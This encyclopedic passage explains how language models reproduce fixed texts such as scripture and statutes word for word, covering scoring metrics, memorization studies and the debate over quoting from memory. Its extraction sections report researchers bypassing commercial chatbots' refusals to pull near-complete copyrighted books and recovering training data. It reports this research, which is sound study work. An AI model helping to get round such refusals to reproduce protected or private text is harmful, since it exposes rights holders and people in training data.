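# Verbatim reproduction of canonical fixed texts by language models

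## Fixed texts, exact wording and how a language model writes a quotation

A fixed text has an authoritative wording, so any change of wording is an error. The main kinds are scripture, statutes, treaty clauses and technical standards. Many people now ask language models to quote these texts. A language model is a program, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that produces text piece by piece from patterns it learned in training. It can often reproduce a famous verse or article word for word without access to a copy. It can also get one word wrong, or produce a passage that appears in no law or scripture, and both errors look like accurate quotations.

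Fixed texts, unlike most writing, don't tolerate paraphrase, because readers attach consequences to particular words. In American law the standard example is the difference between "shall" and "may". The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kingdomware Techs., Inc. v. United States* (2016) restates the usual reading, that "shall" connotes a requirement and "may" implies discretion. In *Murphy v. Smith* (2018), that difference decided how much a prisoner who wins a civil rights suit must pay his lawyers. The statute says that a portion of the prisoner's judgment, up to 25 percent, "shall be applied to satisfy" the lawyers' fees. On a judgment of $100,000 with fees of $30,000, a court therefore has to take the full $25,000. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the Court, reasoned that Congress could easily have replaced "shall" with "may" if it had wanted to leave the amount to the judge.

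Courts are less consistent about "shall" than this suggests. A drafting article from the State Bar of Michigan describes a court that held that "shall" in a statute imposed no duty. The court said the word simply signified the future tense, gave an official authority to act, and was "directory, not mandatory". If anything, this is a reason to quote the word more carefully, since a lawyer can only argue over what "shall" means if the quoted clause still contains it.

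A single wrong vowel can make a quotation from the Qur'an inaccurate. Arabic script writes short vowels as small marks, called diacritics, above or below the letters. Verse 9:3 declares that God is free of obligation to the polytheists, and then adds "and His Messenger". The language-teaching site Arabic for Nerds goes through the possible endings of that last word. With the vowel *u* (*rasūluhu*), the Messenger joins God in disowning the polytheists. With *i* (*rasūlihi*), God disowns both the polytheists and His own Messenger, which is blasphemy. The grammar allows both. A third ending, with *a*, would also be grammatical and would keep the meaning intact, but it would still misquote the standard text.

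### Exact against which copy?

Fixed texts still come in versions. Exodus 20:13 is "Thou shalt not kill" in the King James Bible and "You shall not murder" in several modern translations, and each is correct for its own edition. Amendments change the wording of statutes. The United Nations Charter has five equally authentic language versions, so an English translation of the French text may state the law correctly without matching the wording of the English Charter. Early copies of the US Second Amendment differ in their commas. Even Gorsuch's opinion first appeared with a notice asking readers to report typographical errors, so that the Court could correct them before printing the volume.

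*The Prophet said so!* (2024), a study of religious quotation on Arabic social media, treats the Qur'an as having a single version, so checking a quotation means checking whether the string of characters occurs in the book. It contrasts the Qur'an with hadith, the reports of the Prophet's sayings, which have hundreds of thousands of variants and which Muslims may pass on by meaning rather than exact wording. A hadith has a fixed text only within a particular collection.

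For practical checking, though, the Qur'an has versions too. Muslims recite it in several canonical readings. *A computational system to handle the orthographic layer of tajwid* (2025) notes that the Hafs reading is the most widespread today, while Warsh remains common in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, and that the Cairo edition has spelling conventions that differ from modern standard Arabic. Digital copies can also contain errors. According to *Statistical Parsing by Machine Learning from a Classical Arabic Treebank* (2015), the top Google result for verse 68:38 in January 2008 had a misspelled word. The Tanzil project, which released its digital text that year, compared earlier digital copies, ran the result through rules drawn from traditional grammar, and then checked it by hand, counting letters and diacritics verse by verse against a printed edition. Tanzil supplies the text in two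 spellings, the traditional Uthmani and the modern Imlaei. *Automatic Pronunciation Error Detection and Correction of the Holy Quran's Learners* (2025) reports choosing Tanzil over the King Fahd Complex's digital text because the latter was still changing.

An "exact" quotation therefore has to match a named reference text, which is the official or agreed copy, identified by its edition, translation or date. Careful tests of language models specify this text. Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) ask models to recite statutory provisions in *GPBam*, a benchmark built on German public-law examinations. They score answers on federal law against a snapshot of 106,354 provisions dated 9 February 2026, so a model loses marks if it correctly recites the wording in force before an amendment.

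The tester also has to say which differences to ignore, a step called normalization. In *IslamicEval 2025*, a competition on finding and repairing misquoted Islamic texts, Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues (2025) told expert annotators to treat a wrong diacritic as an error but to accept missing ones, since everyday Arabic leaves them out. An incomplete verse was also an error, and one error made the whole quotation count as wrong. For the repair task, they removed default marks that carry no information and then required an exact match with the reference. The same answers would score differently under different rules. Below, a *verbatim* quotation is identical to the reference text after stated normalization, and a *near-verbatim* one differs from it by a small, stated number of edits.

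### How a model writes

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed list. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. Llama 1, which Meta released in 2023, has a list of 32,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token on the list, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. A decoding rule then picks the next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after excluding unlikely ones. For example, "top-k" sampling with k = 40 keeps only the forty most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats.

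A language model generates a quotation one token at a time, as it does any other text. An opening quotation mark, a verse number or the words "Article 5 reads" make the kind of wording that followed such openings in training more likely, but they do not open a file or attach a source. If the model memorized the passage during training, the right next token may be overwhelmingly probable. Otherwise, the model still produces a next token, in the same style and within the same quotation marks. Software around the model can look up the official text and add it to the model's input, but the model still copies it out one token at a time.

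The text a language model finds most probable can differ from the exact text. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) prompted the 13-billion-parameter Llama 1 with a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and calculated the probabilities of various continuations under top-k sampling. Fitzgerald's exact words had a probability of 0.1431, so the model would produce them about one time in seven. Greedy decoding, which many people would expect to be the safer setting, always produces a slightly different wording here, one with a probability of 0.1477. A third close variant brings the total to 0.3579, so the model is more likely to give one of the two slightly wrong versions than the right one. A user who asks only once has no sign of which version they received.

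*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) also points out that each token a model chooses becomes a permanent part of the text on which all later choices depend, and that an early local error cannot be undone. Models sometimes correct an error later in the text, which works well enough in an argument but leaves the wrong word inside the quotation marks in a quotation, unless the model drafted the passage where the reader doesn't see it.

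### What a small error rate does to a long passage

The probability that a whole passage comes out right is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken on the condition that everything before it was right:

$$P(\text{whole passage}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.999, it will reproduce a 50-token verse exactly about 95% of the time (0.999 to the power of 50), but a 1,000-token article only about 37% of the time. At 0.9999 per token, the figure for the article rises to about 90%. Reaching 99% takes roughly 0.99999, or one error per 100,000 tokens.

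This calculation has a history as an argument against language models in general, and Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to it. Errors are not spread evenly, they argue. Perhaps 5% to 10% of tokens are real decision points, and the rest follow almost automatically from grammar and context. They propose two error rates in place of one:

$$P \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

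Here *k* is the number of key tokens among *n*, and the two *e* terms are the error rates for key and other tokens. The objection is right that the risk is uneven, but this helps fixed texts less than essays. If a 1,000-token article has 90 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the other tokens carry no risk, a model will reproduce it without error about 40% of the time. That is almost exactly the result when the same total risk is spread evenly. The gentler curve that Arbuzov and colleagues predict depends on *k* growing more slowly than the text, which is plausible for an essay on one theme but much less obvious for a statute, where each new paragraph brings its own arbitrary choices of wording. They also class a swapped synonym as a minor error with no later effect, but in a statute the swap is itself a failure. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states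 that under exact token match, any single token error is terminal. The two-rate model is a synthesis of other people's findings, and Arbuzov and colleagues say that nobody has yet measured its terms together on one benchmark.

There is better evidence that errors cluster after the first one. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* took the 50-token openings of paragraphs, replaced one token at a time with a random one, and let the model continue greedily for another 50 tokens. For some memorized paragraphs, replacing a single distinctive token, even an early one, made up to 45 of the next 50 tokens differ from the original. The altered continuations were still mostly grammatical and sensible. Paragraphs the model had not memorized were even easier to turn into paraphrases. The result is from 2024 and the errors were artificial, but it is consistent with a model making one error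 in a familiar passage and then continuing fluently in different words.

Newer work finds a similar effect in long tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models did better over many steps when the experimenters removed older turns, and the mistakes in them, from the context. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarizes the finding by saying that errors in the history cause further errors, regardless of model size. It adds that the effect disappears in "thinking" mode, where a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The tasks were dictionary lookups and running sums, so applying the finding to quotation is a guess.

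The number of exact quotations has to be counted directly, because it depends on how errors cluster as well as on the token error rate. Suppose 100 articles of 1,000 tokens each contain 100 wrong tokens in total, an error rate of 0.1%. If the errors fall independently, about 37 articles will contain no errors. If they come in runs of ten, there are only ten runs, so at least 90 articles will contain no errors, unless a run straddles two articles.

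### Scoring a quotation

The simplest measure is *exact match*, which gives one point if the output equals the reference text after normalization and zero otherwise. It is the natural standard for a fixed text, but an output with one variant spelling scores zero, just as an invented verse does.

*Edit distance*, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, counted in characters, tokens or words. *Word error rate* is the edit distance in words divided by the number of words in the reference text.

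*ROUGE-L*, which came out of research on automatic summaries, is based on the longest sequence of words that an output and a reference text share in the same order, with gaps allowed. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) gives the example of the reference "The weather is cold today" and the output "It is freezing today". The longest shared sequence is "is … today", which has two words. Precision is 0.5, because the output has four words, and recall is 0.4, because the reference has five. The usual score is the harmonic mean of the two, about 0.44.

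If the word "not" is deleted from a 50-word clause, the clause means the opposite, but its ROUGE-L score is still 0.99. The 49 remaining words all match in order, so precision is 49/49 and recall is 49/50. Other kinds of damage to the same clause score as follows, and exact match gives all four a zero unless normalization removes the spelling differences.

| Change to a 50-word clause | Effect on the rule | Edit distance in words | Word error rate | ROUGE-L |
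|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" deleted | reversed | 1 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| "may" for "shall" | duty becomes a choice | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| "judgement" for "judgment" | none | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| last ten words missing | cut short, no wrong word | 10 | 0.20 | 0.89 |

ROUGE-L can give a high score to a misquotation that reverses the meaning of the text, and the score rises with the length of the passage. In 1631 the royal printers in London left "not" out of the seventh commandment and published "Thou shalt commit adultery". That omission would lower the ROUGE-L score of the five-word sentence to 0.89, but omitting "not" from a 500-word article would lower the score only to 0.999. *Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) lists high scores for opposite meanings among the measure's basic faults, and *Similarity between Units of Natural Language* (2022) gives four pairs of sentences that have the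 same ROUGE scores, although the differences matter much more in some pairs than in others.

Word error rate has the same problem. *A Corpus-Aligned Uthmani-to-Standard Quranic Word Mapping and a Deterministic Recitation Validator* (2026) describes a tool that grades recited verses, classifies any rate up to 0.10 as minor errors and gives encouraging feedback. Omitting "not" from a 50-word verse gives a rate of 0.02, so it would count as minor. Counting edits can also overstate mistakes. *What Counts as a Mistake?* (2026), about an app for people memorizing the Qur'an, reports that a human listener would accept many of the differences between a transcript and the reference, such as a phrase repeated after a breath or a spelling that doesn't affect the sound.

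ROUGE-L remains common in tests of legal recall because it gives partial credit, which helps to rank models that rarely get a whole provision right. Zubaer and colleagues use it without reducing words to their stems, so a changed German word ending lowers the score. Their prompt asks for the exact wording or, failing that, the most detailed summary possible. A summary and an inaccurate quotation can therefore get similar scores. Averaging also hides how errors are distributed. A mean of 0.90 over a hundred provisions could come from ninety perfect recitations and ten with no words in common with the law, or from a hundred recitations with every tenth word wrong, none of them fit to quote.

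## Four views on whether a model should quote from memory

People who build, study and use language models disagree about whether a model should quote a fixed text from memory. Some want models to recall more text and recall it better. Others want the wording to come from an official copy, and others want the model to decline unless there is good evidence that it has the passage right. Rights holders object to long verbatim passages even when every word is correct. These groups seldom respond to one another, and some people hold more than one of these views.

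### Models can recall, and should

In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) wanted to use memorization for "a positive purpose", although researchers usually treat it as a problem because training data contains private information and copyrighted work. They reasoned that a sentence copied exactly from a trusted source is not a fabrication, so a model that copies more should fabricate less. They added an instruction such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to each question, without supplying any documents, and the models of the time quoted more.

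The premise that answers with more quotation contain fewer fabrications holds up fairly well. Weller and colleagues measured quotation by the share of 25-character sequences in an answer that occur somewhere in Wikipedia. In a manual check of 200 answers, they found fabrications in 20% of those in the lowest score band and 6% of those in the highest. For a fixed text, though, the measure penalizes small errors as little as ROUGE-L does. If a model drops "not" from a 300-character clause, about 91% of the sequences still match. Each sequence is also only about five words long, and the matches can come from different places. One model, told to use Wikipedia and asked to complete Smokey Bear's slogan about preventing forest fires, answered "Only you can remember". The instruction had brought its explanation closer to Wikipedia's wording, but the slogan was still wrong.

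Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, had models recite a relevant passage before answering a question. They compare the model to a student in a closed-book exam asked for the tenth decimal of π. The student has probably never read a sentence that states that digit, but can recite the first ten decimals and read off the last. In the experiments, the prompt showed a few questions paired with passages. The model then wrote a passage from memory and used it to answer a new question. It did this 20 times, and the researchers kept the most common answer. With Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM, this raised accuracy on real search queries from 25.8% to 28.7%. But the gain is in answer accuracy, and a passage with a wrong word can still lead to the right answer.

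One refinement by Sun and colleagues suits fixed texts well. Each Wikipedia passage has a unique label made up of its page title, section titles and paragraph number. They had the model generate several of these labels by sampling, for variety, and then write out each passage by greedy decoding, for accuracy. Training data usually omits the section titles, so they had to train the model further to connect labels with passages. Scripture and statutes already have such labels. "John 3:16" appears next to its wording in a great many copies, so a model may well learn the connection in ordinary training.

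Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) argue in *Verifiable by Design* that quotations from memory are much easier to check than answers from a model that has been given documents or made to cite them. Such a model can still depart from the documents, so the reader has to compare them with the answer. With an exact quotation, software only has to check whether the string occurs in the trusted source. They therefore trained models to prefer answers that quote more, a method they call Quote-Tuning, and more than doubled the amount of quotation in one test. They conclude that current models have "abundant underutilized potential" to make their own output checkable.

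That is a good argument for exact quotation, but a weaker one for quoting from memory. Zhang and colleagues need a copy of Wikipedia to choose their training examples and check the results, and anyone who has the official text to check against could display it instead. They also acknowledge that their score doesn't distinguish many short quotations from a few long ones, whereas a lawyer who asks for an article of a statute needs a single long quotation.

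Some users, such as Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger, find recall good enough already. In *How to set up your LLM as a Bible study tutor*, an undated guide that mentions Claude 4.6, he calls models' quotation of the Bible "stunningly accurate". The worst mistakes he has caught are wrong punctuation at the end of a verse and, once, a parenthetical clause missing from the middle of one. But he recommends instructing the model to double-check its quotations, search the web if it is at all unsure, and fetch long Hebrew and Greek passages from online files. Some of the accuracy he describes may therefore come from looking verses up.

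### The wording should come from an official copy

IslamicEval, the competition on misquoted Islamic texts, tested whether software can repair a quotation after a model has produced it. Teams were good at finding the quotations in a model's answer and fairly good at judging them. The best team labelled 89.8% correctly as accurate or inaccurate, when calling everything accurate would have scored 70%. Teams did worse at correcting misquotations. The best team scored 68.2%, and a system that declared every misquotation beyond repair would have scored 67.5%.

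That second figure also means that about two-thirds of the misquotations had no valid correction. Mubarak and colleagues conclude that systems should prevent errors while the model is writing. They suggest retrieval-augmented generation, which adds passages from authentic sources to the model's input. The misquotations came from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. A larger model's errors might more often be close enough to a real verse to fix, but a repair tool would still be of little use for invented verses.

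Bobby Gruenewald, the chief executive of the Bible app YouVersion, reaches a similar conclusion out of concern for readers. Christian Today's *AI still too inaccurate when it comes to Scripture, says YouVersion founder* quotes him as saying that every word and punctuation mark in a translation is meaningful, and that even the best model misquotes scripture at least 15% of the time. Users who haven't memorized the Bible may not notice the errors. Christianity Today's *YouVersion’s Biggest Problem Is Claude, ChatGPT Misquoting the Bible* (2026) describes his fear that chatbots could undo the work of Bible translators for a generation.

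An app that people trust for its Bible text also has more to lose than a general chatbot. According to *Verfälscht ChatGPT die Bibel?* (2026), a German report on the Christianity Today interview, YouVersion built a prototype chatbot several years ago, but the company's leaders doubted the prototype's reliability and have never put an open-ended chatbot in the app. Gruenewald worries that users give spiritual authority to whatever appears in the app. The app does use AI for search, so someone looking for comfort in grief gets better verses than a keyword search would find. The words on the screen still come straight from the Bible text. Feuerborn (2026), in *A Blessing For Ministries*, reports that YouVersion has also begun to let other developers display Bible text from its platform for free.

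Gruenewald objects to inaccurate recall but doesn't rule out accurate recall. YouVersion is working with AI companies on benchmarks for Bible quotation, and he has offered to help developers get access to reliable texts if their models can quote consistently. In March, Israel365 News' *YouVersion CEO* (2026) reported that no model had yet met that standard. If one did, he would presumably have less reason to insist on an outside copy, though a retrieval system would still have the advantage of identifying the edition it quotes.

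### Quote when the evidence is good, and otherwise decline

A model that recites Genesis perfectly but garbles Obadiah should be allowed to quote the first and decline to quote the second. Rushdi, Khan and Akengin point out in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite* that no system in IslamicEval could abstain on any quotation. They consider confidently fabricated scripture worse than ordinary hallucination, which is a reason to let a model abstain rather than force it to guess.

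Their reasoning fits a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that a quotation is exact, *c* the harm done by a wrong one, and *m* the cost to the reader of getting none. Quoting is worthwhile when the expected harm is smaller than the cost of declining:

$$(1-p)\,c < m \quad\text{or}\quad p > 1-\frac{m}{c}$$

If a misquotation is 20 times as bad as no quotation, the model should quote only when it has more than a 95% chance of being right. A system that declines to quote can still give the reference, explain what the passage is about and link to the official text, which makes *m* fairly small.

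The difficulty is estimating *p*. Rushdi and colleagues use a software wrapper that compares seven model outputs for the same quotation, instead of relying on a model's reported confidence. The wrapper abstains when the outputs differ too much, and in their experiment the remaining answers were more accurate. They tested it on corrections of misquoted passages, but the same idea would apply to a first attempt at quotation. Agreement doesn't prove that a quotation is correct, though, because several models trained on the same web pages could reproduce the same mistake. For example, many people quote the First Epistle to Timothy as saying that money is the root of all evil, when the King James Version has "the love of money".

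### Models should not produce long passages verbatim

For rights holders, accurate recall is the problem. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and its complaint included long extracts from its articles that a model had reproduced almost word for word. The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics. They argue that a model that can supply a work on request competes with it, and that the developer has copied the work without paying for it. A misquotation still leaves the reader a reason to get the original. Courts have begun to rule on these claims.

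Developers have partly accepted the point. OpenAI responded to the Times by calling such output a rare bug it was working to eliminate. GitHub lets users of Copilot, its coding assistant, block suggestions that match public code. A developer can hardly check the ownership of every text in a training set of this size, so a rule against long matches is a practical way to limit the risk. Zhang and colleagues, who advocate recall, also warn that people could use methods like theirs to extract sensitive information from training data, and say models should learn to quote only from trusted public sources.

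Fixed texts fit awkwardly into this dispute because their copyright status varies. Nobody owns the wording of a US federal statute, but publishers hold the copyright in many modern Bible translations, and standards bodies sell their standards. A filter based only on match length will treat all of these the same. Few rights holders would object to a model reciting a statute, so the position is easier to defend as a rule about protected texts than as a rule about long passages.

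### The questions that divide them

Much of this disagreement is about facts, and each position needs particular facts to be true.

| Question | Recall | Official copy | Selective quotation | No long passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How predictable is storage? | Enough to say which texts a model can quote | Makes no difference | Can be patchy, if the gaps are detectable | Too unpredictable to rule out protected text |
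| How reliable is recall outside the most copied texts? | Reliable, or training can make it so | Unreliable | Right often enough to be useful | Good enough to reproduce protected works |
| Is uncertainty detectable? | Matters only where recall is imperfect | Not well enough to quote on | Yes | Makes no difference |
| Does supplying the text end the errors? | No, or only at a high cost | Yes, at least when software does the copying | Not always, or there is often no copy to supply | Makes no difference without a licence |
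| What does filtering cost? | A great deal | Little, if sourced quotations get through | A lot, if it blocks passages the model has right | Little |

Rights holders and advocates of recall both depend on nearly the same claim, that models can reproduce texts reliably. If models could reproduce only the most famous texts well, most publishers would have little to complain about.

Weller and colleagues found in 2023 that models quoted more when they were larger and when the question concerned things that often appeared together in the training data. What a model has stored is therefore somewhat predictable, but a text's popularity is a poor guide to how well a particular model handles it. In IslamicEval, ALLaM, a 7-billion-parameter model built for Arabic, got 84% of its Qur'an quotations right, while the slightly larger Llama 3.1 got 5%. Outsiders often can't explain such differences because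 they don't know what a model trained on. *IslamicMMLU* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark of Islamic knowledge, acknowledges this uncertainty about its own source texts. Scores on its Qur'an questions differed by as much as 66.8 percentage points between models, although the Qur'an is among the most widely available Arabic texts online.

Results on hadith give an early indication of how well models recall texts other than the most copied ones. Every model in IslamicEval quoted hadith less accurately than the Qur'an. ALLaM, for example, was 84% accurate on the Qur'an and 59% on hadith. Mubarak and colleagues attribute the difference to the size and variety of the hadith collections.

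The evidence on uncertainty gives little reason to expect that models will decline to answer when they should. In *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), a test of knowledge and reasoning in Islamic law, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on only 3.66% of questions, which was slightly high for the group. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o gave the most accurate answers about religious rulings, but that Gemini and the Arabic model Fanar were better at abstaining. Neither study asked for exact wording, and a wrapper like the one Rushdi and colleagues built doesn't depend on the model abstaining when it is unsure.

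In IslamicEval, supplying the text reduced errors but didn't eliminate them. A version of Google's Gemma 2 that the Fanar team had trained further got 65% of its verses right without retrieval and 82% with it. The remaining errors could have come from the search finding the wrong passage or the model miscopying the right one. Software can prevent miscopying by inserting the official text itself, as YouVersion's search does.

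The harm filtering does depends on what the filter blocks. When Weller and colleagues told ChatGPT not to use any information from Wikipedia, its score on one set of questions fell from 35.7 to 32.9. That result may not apply to filters, which act on text the model has already written. Filtering does more direct harm when the text is fixed, because a filter that stops only exact matches would block a correct quotation of a statute but let through a version with one word wrong.

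## What lets a model reproduce a text word for word

Training adjusts a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, so that the model gives a higher probability to the next token in each training text. A model could do this perfectly by memorizing every text in full, but models don't have room for that. For a while, many researchers assumed that large models stored almost nothing word for word. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had an average prediction error only about 10% lower on its training text than on text it hadn't seen.

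Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, found exceptions to this average. They had GPT-2 generate many texts, selected 1,800 to which it assigned suspiciously high probabilities, and found that 604 matched its training data verbatim. By having the model continue some of these, they recovered the complete MIT, Creative Commons and Project Gutenberg licences.

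### Repetition, model size and context

One page in GPT-2's training data listed links to Reddit discussions, some of them many times. Each link contains a six-character code that nobody could guess, so a model can only produce it from memory. Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2 the start of a link and had it generate 10,000 continuations. The largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced every link that appeared at least 33 times and missed those that appeared 17 times or fewer. The smallest version, less than a tenth of the size, produced none, although one link appeared 359 times.

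Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, then looked for the same pattern in all kinds of text. They used GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. Its training data is public, so they could count how often each passage occurs in it. They gave a model the beginning of a passage, let it continue greedily, and counted the passage as memorized if the next 50 tokens, about 25 words, were exactly right. Three things raised the success rate:

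- **Repetition.** Models rarely completed passages that occurred only a few times. The 2.7-billion-parameter model completed 54% of those that occurred 100 times.
- **Model size.** A model ten times as large completed 19 percentage points more of the passages.
- **Length of the prompt.** The largest model completed 33% of passages after seeing 50 tokens and 65% after seeing 450.

All three relationships were roughly log-linear, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of percentage points. For example, going from 10 copies of a passage to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. A handful of extra copies could therefore matter a good deal for a rarely quoted verse, but another sermon quoting a famous one makes almost no difference.

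The percentages are high because the researchers chose equal numbers of passages at each level of repetition, whereas most text on the web isn't repeated hundreds of times. When they took 1,000-token passages at random, the largest model completed only 7% of them.

Repetition also predicted memorization only roughly. T5, a family of models from Google, memorized passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than passages with 159 to 196, apparently because many in the first group were mostly blank space. OPT, a family from Meta, had trained on data that overlapped with GPT-Neo's, but its 66-billion-parameter version memorized less of GPT-Neo's data than the smallest GPT-Neo did. Meta had removed duplicates from OPT's training data, which may explain the difference, though Carlini and colleagues couldn't rule out small differences in the data as the cause.

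Removing duplicates from training data is common, and it should affect fixed texts strongly because every accurate copy of a fixed text is a duplicate. In one comparison from the 2022 study, deduplication cut memorization of passages with fewer than 35 copies from 3.6% to 1.2%. It made no difference for passages with more than about a hundred copies, probably because it always misses some near-duplicates. A famous verse appears on web pages with different commentary and punctuation, so it would presumably survive deduplication better than a subsection that exists in five identical copies.

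### Extraction as a probability

These early tests gave a yes-or-no answer based on one greedy output, which can miss a memorized passage, as in the *Great Gatsby* example above. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that got the first 36 tokens of a passage right but ranked the correct next token second, so greedy decoding continued with a different text. With sampling, the model produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

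They therefore define extraction by probability. Let *p* be the probability that a model continues a given opening with the exact text, which is the product of the token probabilities. The chance of failing once is 1 − *p*, and the chance of failing *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*, so

$$P(\text{at least one exact copy in } n \text{ samples}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Solving for *n* gives the number of samples needed to reach a target probability *q*:

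$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-q)}{\log(1-p)}$$

If *p* is 0.01, a hundred samples have a 63% chance of including the exact text, and 230 samples have a 90% chance. Finding *p* doesn't require sampling, because the model can score the known text in a single pass. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the formula to diffusion models, which don't have to generate text from left to right. Only the calculation of *p* changes, because each token's probability depends on the step at which the model fills it in.

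The formula suits privacy research better than quotation. Someone trying to extract a credit card number can test 230 candidates and keep the one that works. A reader who wants a verse gets one answer, and couldn't pick the right one out of 230 without a copy of the text. For that reader, a *p* of 0.01 means the model is wrong 99% of the time, even though it has memorized the passage.

### Whole books from models anyone can download

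Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used this measure to map memorization across entire books. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. The models' weights were downloadable, so the researchers could read the token probabilities directly. They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time. At each position, they prompted the model with the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%.

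Meeting that threshold requires an average probability of about 87% per token over 50 tokens in a row. To rule out luck, the researchers ran the same test on books published after the models' training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. In one novel, the most probable of some 62,000 passages had about a one in ten quadrillion chance of being generated. Controls like this also matter outside research, because lawyers now cite memorization studies in court. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) sets out when near-verbatim output is valid evidence of memorization, and observes that claims of memorization don't always rest on a valid procedure.

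Most of the models had memorized little or none of most of the books, but there were large exceptions. The table gives the share of a book that lies in passages a model would continue exactly with at least the stated probability.

| Model and book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters), *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
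| Llama 1 (65 billion), same book | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia (12 billion), same book | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion), *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The last column comes closest to what a person quoting a text would need. Even the most thoroughly memorized book in the table looks much less complete in that column, and a passage can count even if the model gets it wrong half the time.

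The 2025 results confirm the three factors but make them less useful for predicting what a model has memorized. Llama 3.1 had memorized only about 0.6% of Books3 on average but nearly all of Orwell's *1984*, so an average of this kind is almost useless for predicting whether a model has memorized a particular statute. Larger models usually memorized more, yet Llama 3.1 had memorized 49.1% of *The Alchemist* while models of about the same size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorized 3.9% and 5.8%. Newer Llama models also tended to memorize more than older ones of similar size, although all of them had trained on Books3. Some part of how developers train their models makes a big difference, but they seldom publish enough detail to identify it.

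A longer prompt can make a model reproduce more of a text, but only the parts it has stored. Extending the prompt from 50 tokens to 800 raised the extractable share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from 12.5% to nearly 80%. In Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, however, the same long passages remained unextractable at every prompt length tested.

Cooper and colleagues also tried to extract all of *Harry Potter* in one run. They gave Llama 3.1 the first few words, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and had it write 50 tokens at a time, working from its own last 3,000 tokens. They used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and settles on the most probable, and they supplied a chapter heading whenever the model tried to stop. This produced a near-perfect copy of a 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Errors evidently need not accumulate when a model has memorized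 a text this well, because 3,000 tokens of nearly correct text are a strong cue for the next 50.

Most of the differences were in spacing, capitals and the marking of italics, but very occasionally the model skipped a one-line paragraph. Hardly anyone would notice the omission in a novel, but a one-line paragraph in a statute may well be the exception to the rule above it.

### Whole books from commercial chatbots

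Commercial models are harder to study because their developers don't publish the weights and train the models to refuse some requests for copyrighted text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied a sentence or two from the start of a book and repeatedly asked for more, without supplying any more of the text. They counted only stretches of at least 100 matching words in the right order. A stretch could contain small gaps, but the words in the gaps didn't count.

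After the researchers bypassed its refusals, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced at least 94% of each of four books: *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. It produced 95.8% of *Harry Potter*, compared with 76.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Gemini's longest continuous near-verbatim passage was 9,070 words. Most other combinations of model and book yielded 10% or less of the text, even though the researchers had mostly chosen books that Llama 3.1 was known to have memorized.

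These numbers can't be used to rank the models, because each comes from a single run and the settings differed from model to model. GPT-4.1 scored low on *Harry Potter* because it refused to continue after the first chapter, so its score doesn't show how much more it could have produced.

The extraction experiments show that commercial chatbots can memorize very long texts. The copies they produce may not be accurate enough to quote, since a book can score 95.8% and still have a wrong word every few lines. The copy of *The Great Gatsby* scored 97.5% but included many pages of repeated text. When the models could no longer reproduce a text, they often continued with the right characters and plot in new words. In GPT-4.1's version of the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, a shadow "emerged from the trees", while in the book it emerges "from the dark of the wood". None of GPT-4.1's text for that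 book counted as extracted.

### Why exact matching undercounts

The *Great Gatsby* example comes from a 2026 study of near-verbatim extraction by Cooper and colleagues, who measured how much memorized text the usual tests miss. They used OLMo 2, a model family with public training data, and 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in that data. They allowed a near-verbatim match to differ from the original by up to five token edits. The figures below are for the 32-billion-parameter version.

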